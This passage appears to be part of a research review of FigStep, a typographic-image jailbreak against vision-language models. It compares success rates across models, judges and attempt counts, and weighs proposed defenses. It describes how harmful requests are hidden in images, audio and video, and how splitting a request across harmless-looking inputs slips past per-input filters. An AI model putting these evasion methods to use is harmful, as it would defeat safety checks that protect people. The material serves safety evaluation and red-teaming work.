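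This helps explain why vision-language models are less safe than the language models they contain. It explains less of the cross-modal alignment gap, because weaker refusals affect typed requests too. The gap can also arise when the language model is unchanged, as it did in MiniGPT-4, whose visual training did not alter Llama 2.

### Failing to register harm or failing to act on it

If the language model is intact, the trouble may lie in the vectors that the connector sends it. In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) measured how far image vectors lie from text vectors inside several models. Models with a greater distance tended to give unsafe answers more often. The correlation was 0.71 for distances measured after full training and 0.78 for distances measured after the connector's first training stage.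 The study describes the sample as five models, and a correlation across five models must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

Their method, ReGap, is a more informative test because it changes the distance. While the connector learns to describe pictures, ReGap adds a penalty equal to the average squared distance between the image and text vectors of each example. On one set of harmful prompts with ordinary photographs, this lowered LLaVA's rate of unsafe answers from 68.3% to 52.0%. On FigStep, LLaVA's rate barely changed, from 59.0% to 58.8%, while the rate for ShareGPT4V, a similar model, fell from 46.9% to 35.1%. Moving image vectors closer to text vectors in general evidently doesn't ensure that the vectors for a harmful request in an image end up where they would trigger a refusal.

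In *Risk Awareness Injection*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors for unsafe keywords in Qwen2-VL's vocabulary with the model's image vectors at each layer, using FigStep and another set of attacks. The image vectors were less similar to the unsafe words when an attack succeeded than when the model refused, and the difference grew in the later layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the language model can recognize harmful content but receives too weak a signal from the image. Topic could explain some of the difference, though, because requests for financial or health advice contain few unsafe words and models tend to answer them in any form.

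Their remedy strengthens the signal without any training. It finds the image vectors most similar to the unsafe words and adds the word vectors to them at the first layer. If that restored refusals, it would be strong evidence that the model already had the ability to refuse. But the reported results are hard to rely on, because they show a pattern that separate measurements would not normally produce. For the model DeepSeek-VL, the attack success rates with the remedy are 15.3% of the undefended rates, to within rounding, across different topics and kinds of image. The rates for each of the four rival defenses are also a fixed fraction of the undefended rates.

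The unlearning experiments are better evidence that the models register some of the harm. Balaji and colleagues compared LLaVA's internal vectors for harmful images before and after textual unlearning and got 0.95, on a scale where 1 means no change. But FigStep's success rate fell from 86% to 1%. The model began to refuse without representing the images very differently, so its vectors probably already contained the information it needed. HiddenDetect's results also support this.

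On this reading, the models detect the harm, but too weakly to trigger their original refusals. Training on text can then work by making the model refuse at a weaker signal, which would also explain why it fails on images in unfamiliar styles. But unlearning could have produced the same results by teaching LLaVA to refuse any request in FigStep's format. Testing harmless requests in typographic images would help distinguish these explanations for both textual unlearning and VLGuard.

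## How later research used FigStep, and how newer models score

Gong and colleagues proposed FigStep to check whether a model's safety training covers images as well as text, and it has since become a standard test. Some researchers reuse the questions and images from SafeBench. AdaShield and VLGuard did this to test their defenses, and JailBreakV-28K, a larger collection of attacks on vision-language models, also draws on FigStep. Other researchers use only the attack, with different harmful requests. Two studies can therefore both report FigStep scores without using any of the same questions.

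Garak, an open-source scanner that checks language models for security weaknesses, includes two ready-made FigStep tests (called probes), one for the full SafeBench and one for the SafeBench-Tiny sample. Neither runs by default, so a model can pass a routine scan without being tested on FigStep.

### Results for Llama 4 and GPT-4o

In *Beyond Text* (October 2025), Kumar, Jena and colleagues tested simple changes to images and audio on several newer models. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products. They apparently tried each question once, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

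On Meta's Llama 4 models, FigStep succeeded on 9.1% of general harmful requests but on 75% of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. FigStep-Pro, the strongest variant in the original study, reached 40.8% and 89%, respectively. The same questions rarely worked when typed as text. No image attack succeeded more than 24% of the time on GPT-4o or the open model GLM-4.5V, though Kumar and colleagues note that this may partly reflect overcautious answers. They write that FigStep-Pro exceeds 70% on the weapons-related questions for every model, but their own results contradict this.

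The supplement to *Models as Lego Builders*, a paper at the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, gives a more recent and even lower success rate for FigStep-Pro on GPT-4o, 7.1% compared with 62% in the original study. The drop isn't a direct measure of progress, because the tests were so different. The 7.1% matches 5 successes on 70 questions from AdvBench-M, a set on topics such as explosives, drugs and hacking. AdvBench-M has no equivalent of the requests for advice that make up 30% of SafeBench. OpenAI has also released several versions of GPT-4o under the same name.

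The number of attempts also affects the score. If the 7.1% comes from single attempts, a model that failed at that rate on each independent try would fail at least once on 31% of questions in five tries and 52% in ten. The choice of judge is less likely to explain the difference. The newer figure apparently comes from the classifier Llama Guard 3 rather than from people, but in a check of 70 answers, Llama Guard classified 67.1% as successes, compared with 61.4% for human reviewers.

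In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) give better evidence of a real change. They tried the ordinary FigStep attack on GPT-4o with 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests. None of the attempts succeeded, with one attempt per request and GPT-4o-mini scoring the answers.

In the original study, the same attack succeeded on 48% of questions for GPT-4o. Even if the attack succeeded on every request for advice, it must also have succeeded on at least about 26% of the questions on harmful topics. Zero successes in 313 attempts suggest a true rate below about 1% per attempt, or less than 10% over ten independent attempts. GPT-4o therefore probably became more resistant to FigStep. Stricter scoring may explain part of the drop, because GPT-4o-mini marked down vague or unconvincing answers.

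### Scores on models of 2025 and 2026

Chen and colleagues tested four other models in the same way. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with requests from HarmBench, another public set. Three AI models judged each answer, and an attack counted as a success only if the answer was clear, useful and detailed enough to act on.

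The table's last column gives the highest success rate among the other image attacks in the same study, measured with one attempt for the StrongREJECT rows and five for the HarmBench rows.

| Questions | Model | FigStep, one attempt | FigStep, five attempts | Strongest other image attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o | 0% | – | 83% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | – | 32% |
| | Qwen3-VL 8B | 13% | – | 90% |
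| | Gemma 3 4B | 29% | – | 96% |
| | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 73% | – | 84% |
| HarmBench | GPT-5.2 | 3.0% | 3.8% | 14.4% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 10.1% | 48.6% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 10.1% | 10.1% | 97.5% |
| | Qwen3-VL 32B | 11.3% | 11.3% | 87.4% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.0% | 45.9% | 40.9% |
| | Qwen3-VL 235B | 37.0% | 49.1% | 86.2% |

FigStep still works on some of these models. With five attempts, it succeeded on nearly half of the questions against Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-VL 235B, the largest Qwen3-VL model. Larger models aren't necessarily safer, since the 235B model failed more than four times as often as the 32B version.

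The HarmBench columns may not cover the same questions. All the five-attempt figures fit a set of 159 questions, but four of the one-attempt figures fit a set of 100 and can't come from 159. The extra attempts may therefore not fully explain Claude Haiku 4.5's rise from 33.0% to 45.9%.

*Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting*, a study of video jailbreaks by Wang, He and colleagues, also tested FigStep. It used 160 questions from JailBreakV-28K, with one attempt per question and Llama Guard 3 as the judge. FigStep succeeded on 22.5% of the questions against GPT-4.1-nano and 14.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

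In the same study, FigStep's success rate on Qwen2-VL varied with the judge. Over 2,000 questions, it was 31.8% according to Llama Guard and 42.9% according to GPT-4o-mini. Chen and colleagues found differences of up to 18 percentage points between judges. A ten-point gap between two studies may therefore reflect different judges rather than any difference between the models.

### Typed and image requests compared

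Some newer models handle harmful requests in images better than typed ones, at least on some tests. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) compared the two using 1,000 prompts from SALAD-Bench, another set of harmful requests. On GPT-4o, typed attacks succeeded 36% of the time and image attacks 8%. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 47% and 22%. Mistral Large 3 and a small Qwen3-VL model did about equally badly on both. The team deliberately made some images hard to read, which may partly explain the lower image rates.

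Azulay and colleagues tested typed and image versions of each of their own attacks, and neither version was consistently more successful. On Claude Haiku 4.5, one attack succeeded 40.9% of the time with images and 10.7% with text. Another succeeded less often with images on all five models that had results for both versions, including Claude Haiku 4.5, where it succeeded 13.8% of the time with images and 39.6% with text. The models misunderstood the image version of that attack more often, so some of the lower image scores may reflect confusion rather than refusal, and could rise as models get better at interpreting pictures.

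The cross-modal alignment gap that Gong and colleagues found in 2023 no longer appears consistently in these models. Its size and even its direction depend on the model and the attack.

### What a low FigStep score proves

GPT-4o's results show most clearly why FigStep alone is not a reliable test. The model resisted every FigStep attempt in Chen and colleagues' test, yet it failed 83% of the time against another attack that also puts the request in an image as text. Its resistance to FigStep therefore can't come from a general ability to refuse harmful requests in images. OpenAI may have trained the model on FigStep, which has been public since 2023, or on something similar. Alternatively, a filter outside the model may recognize such images.

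Qwen3-VL 8B shows the same pattern, with FigStep succeeding 13% of the time and the strongest other attack 90%. A filter can't explain this gap, because Chen and colleagues ran the model themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks more generally robust, since four of the five attacks succeeded 3% of the time or less, but the fifth succeeded 32% of the time.

A low score can also come from training that carries over to new attacks, as VLGuard's apparently did. To tell which explanation applies, a tester needs attacks the developer hasn't trained on, access to the model without its filters, and harmless requests in the same kind of image.

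OpenAI's own jailbreak tests meet two of these conditions. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tests the model without the extra safeguards it uses in production, and half the prompts in its fixed tests come from an attacking model that OpenAI did not use to generate training data. The tests cover biological, violent and cybersecurity risks, but their description doesn't mention images.

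OpenAI also tests its models with prohibited requests that combine text and images. It reports that GPT-6 Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, except for a statistically insignificant decline on hate content. These results are more relevant to the cross-modal alignment gap, but OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether the requests were disguised, as they are in a jailbreak.

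Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has no separate section on harmful requests in images. Across Anthropic's standard tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Safety instructions in the system prompt on Anthropic's website improved the results.

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives its score for images only as a change of −0.33 percentage points from Gemini 3.0 Pro. Without the underlying rate, readers can't tell how often the model answers harmful requests in images. Google now has newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon, which has an October 2026 card listed on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page.

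### Harm spread across several inputs

Later attacks split a harmful request across inputs that each look harmless, so defenders have to judge what the inputs mean together. The attack in *Models as Lego Builders* works this way. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 62.9% of the test questions, compared with 7.1% for FigStep-Pro on the same questions.

A filter that checks each input separately can't catch this, however accurate it is. A photograph of a schoolchild is harmless, and so is a typed request for a mocking poem about "this person", but together they amount to a request for help with bullying. A filter that passes every harmless photograph and sentence will also pass this pair, and making it stricter would only block ordinary photographs and requests. An OCR filter has the same limitation, since it can read the text in an image perfectly and still find nothing harmful in it.

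Chen and colleagues tried to detect one such attack with simple image statistics (the complexity and compressed file size of parts of the image), but these didn't reliably separate it from ordinary photographs.

Checking the model's answer is more promising, because a harmful answer is usually explicit even when the request is not. Azulay and colleagues ran a small text classifier, Qwen3Guard, on answers to one of their attacks, and it flagged most of the harmful answers and few of the refusals. But refusals are easy to tell apart from harmful instructions. A harder test would measure how often the classifier flags legitimate answers on sensitive subjects, such as advice on storing dangerous chemicals safely.

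### Video and audio

Because attacks can also come through speech and video, developers have to test refusals separately for each kind of input a model accepts. Kumar and colleagues found that unaltered spoken versions of their weapons-related questions succeeded 25% of the time on GPT-4o's audio model and 19% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Simple changes to the sound raised the rate to about 75% on some models. On general harmful requests, most audio attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, so safety training seems to carry over to speech better for some topics than for others.

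Wang and colleagues developed a video attack that succeeded 36.4% of the time on average across five models, compared with 25.9% for FigStep's images. They also proposed a defense, a system prompt that tells the model to treat video as a separate kind of input and examine it strictly, and compared it with the system prompt from the FigStep study.

| System prompt | FigStep's images | New video attack |
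|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 38.8% |
| FigStep's | 8.1% | 35.6% |
| Video-aware | 0.6% | 26.3% |

The figures are consistent with a test of 160 questions, probably on Qwen2.5-VL, whose undefended score matches one the team reports elsewhere. If so, FigStep succeeded on only one question when the video-aware prompt was used, but the video attack still succeeded on 42, about two-thirds as many as before. A developer who tested the prompt only against FigStep would have concluded that it solved the problem.

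The prompt's instruction to examine every video strictly could also easily make the model refuse harmless requests, as FigStep's prompt made CogVLM do with images in the AdaShield tests. The main results don't include harmless videos, so they don't measure this.
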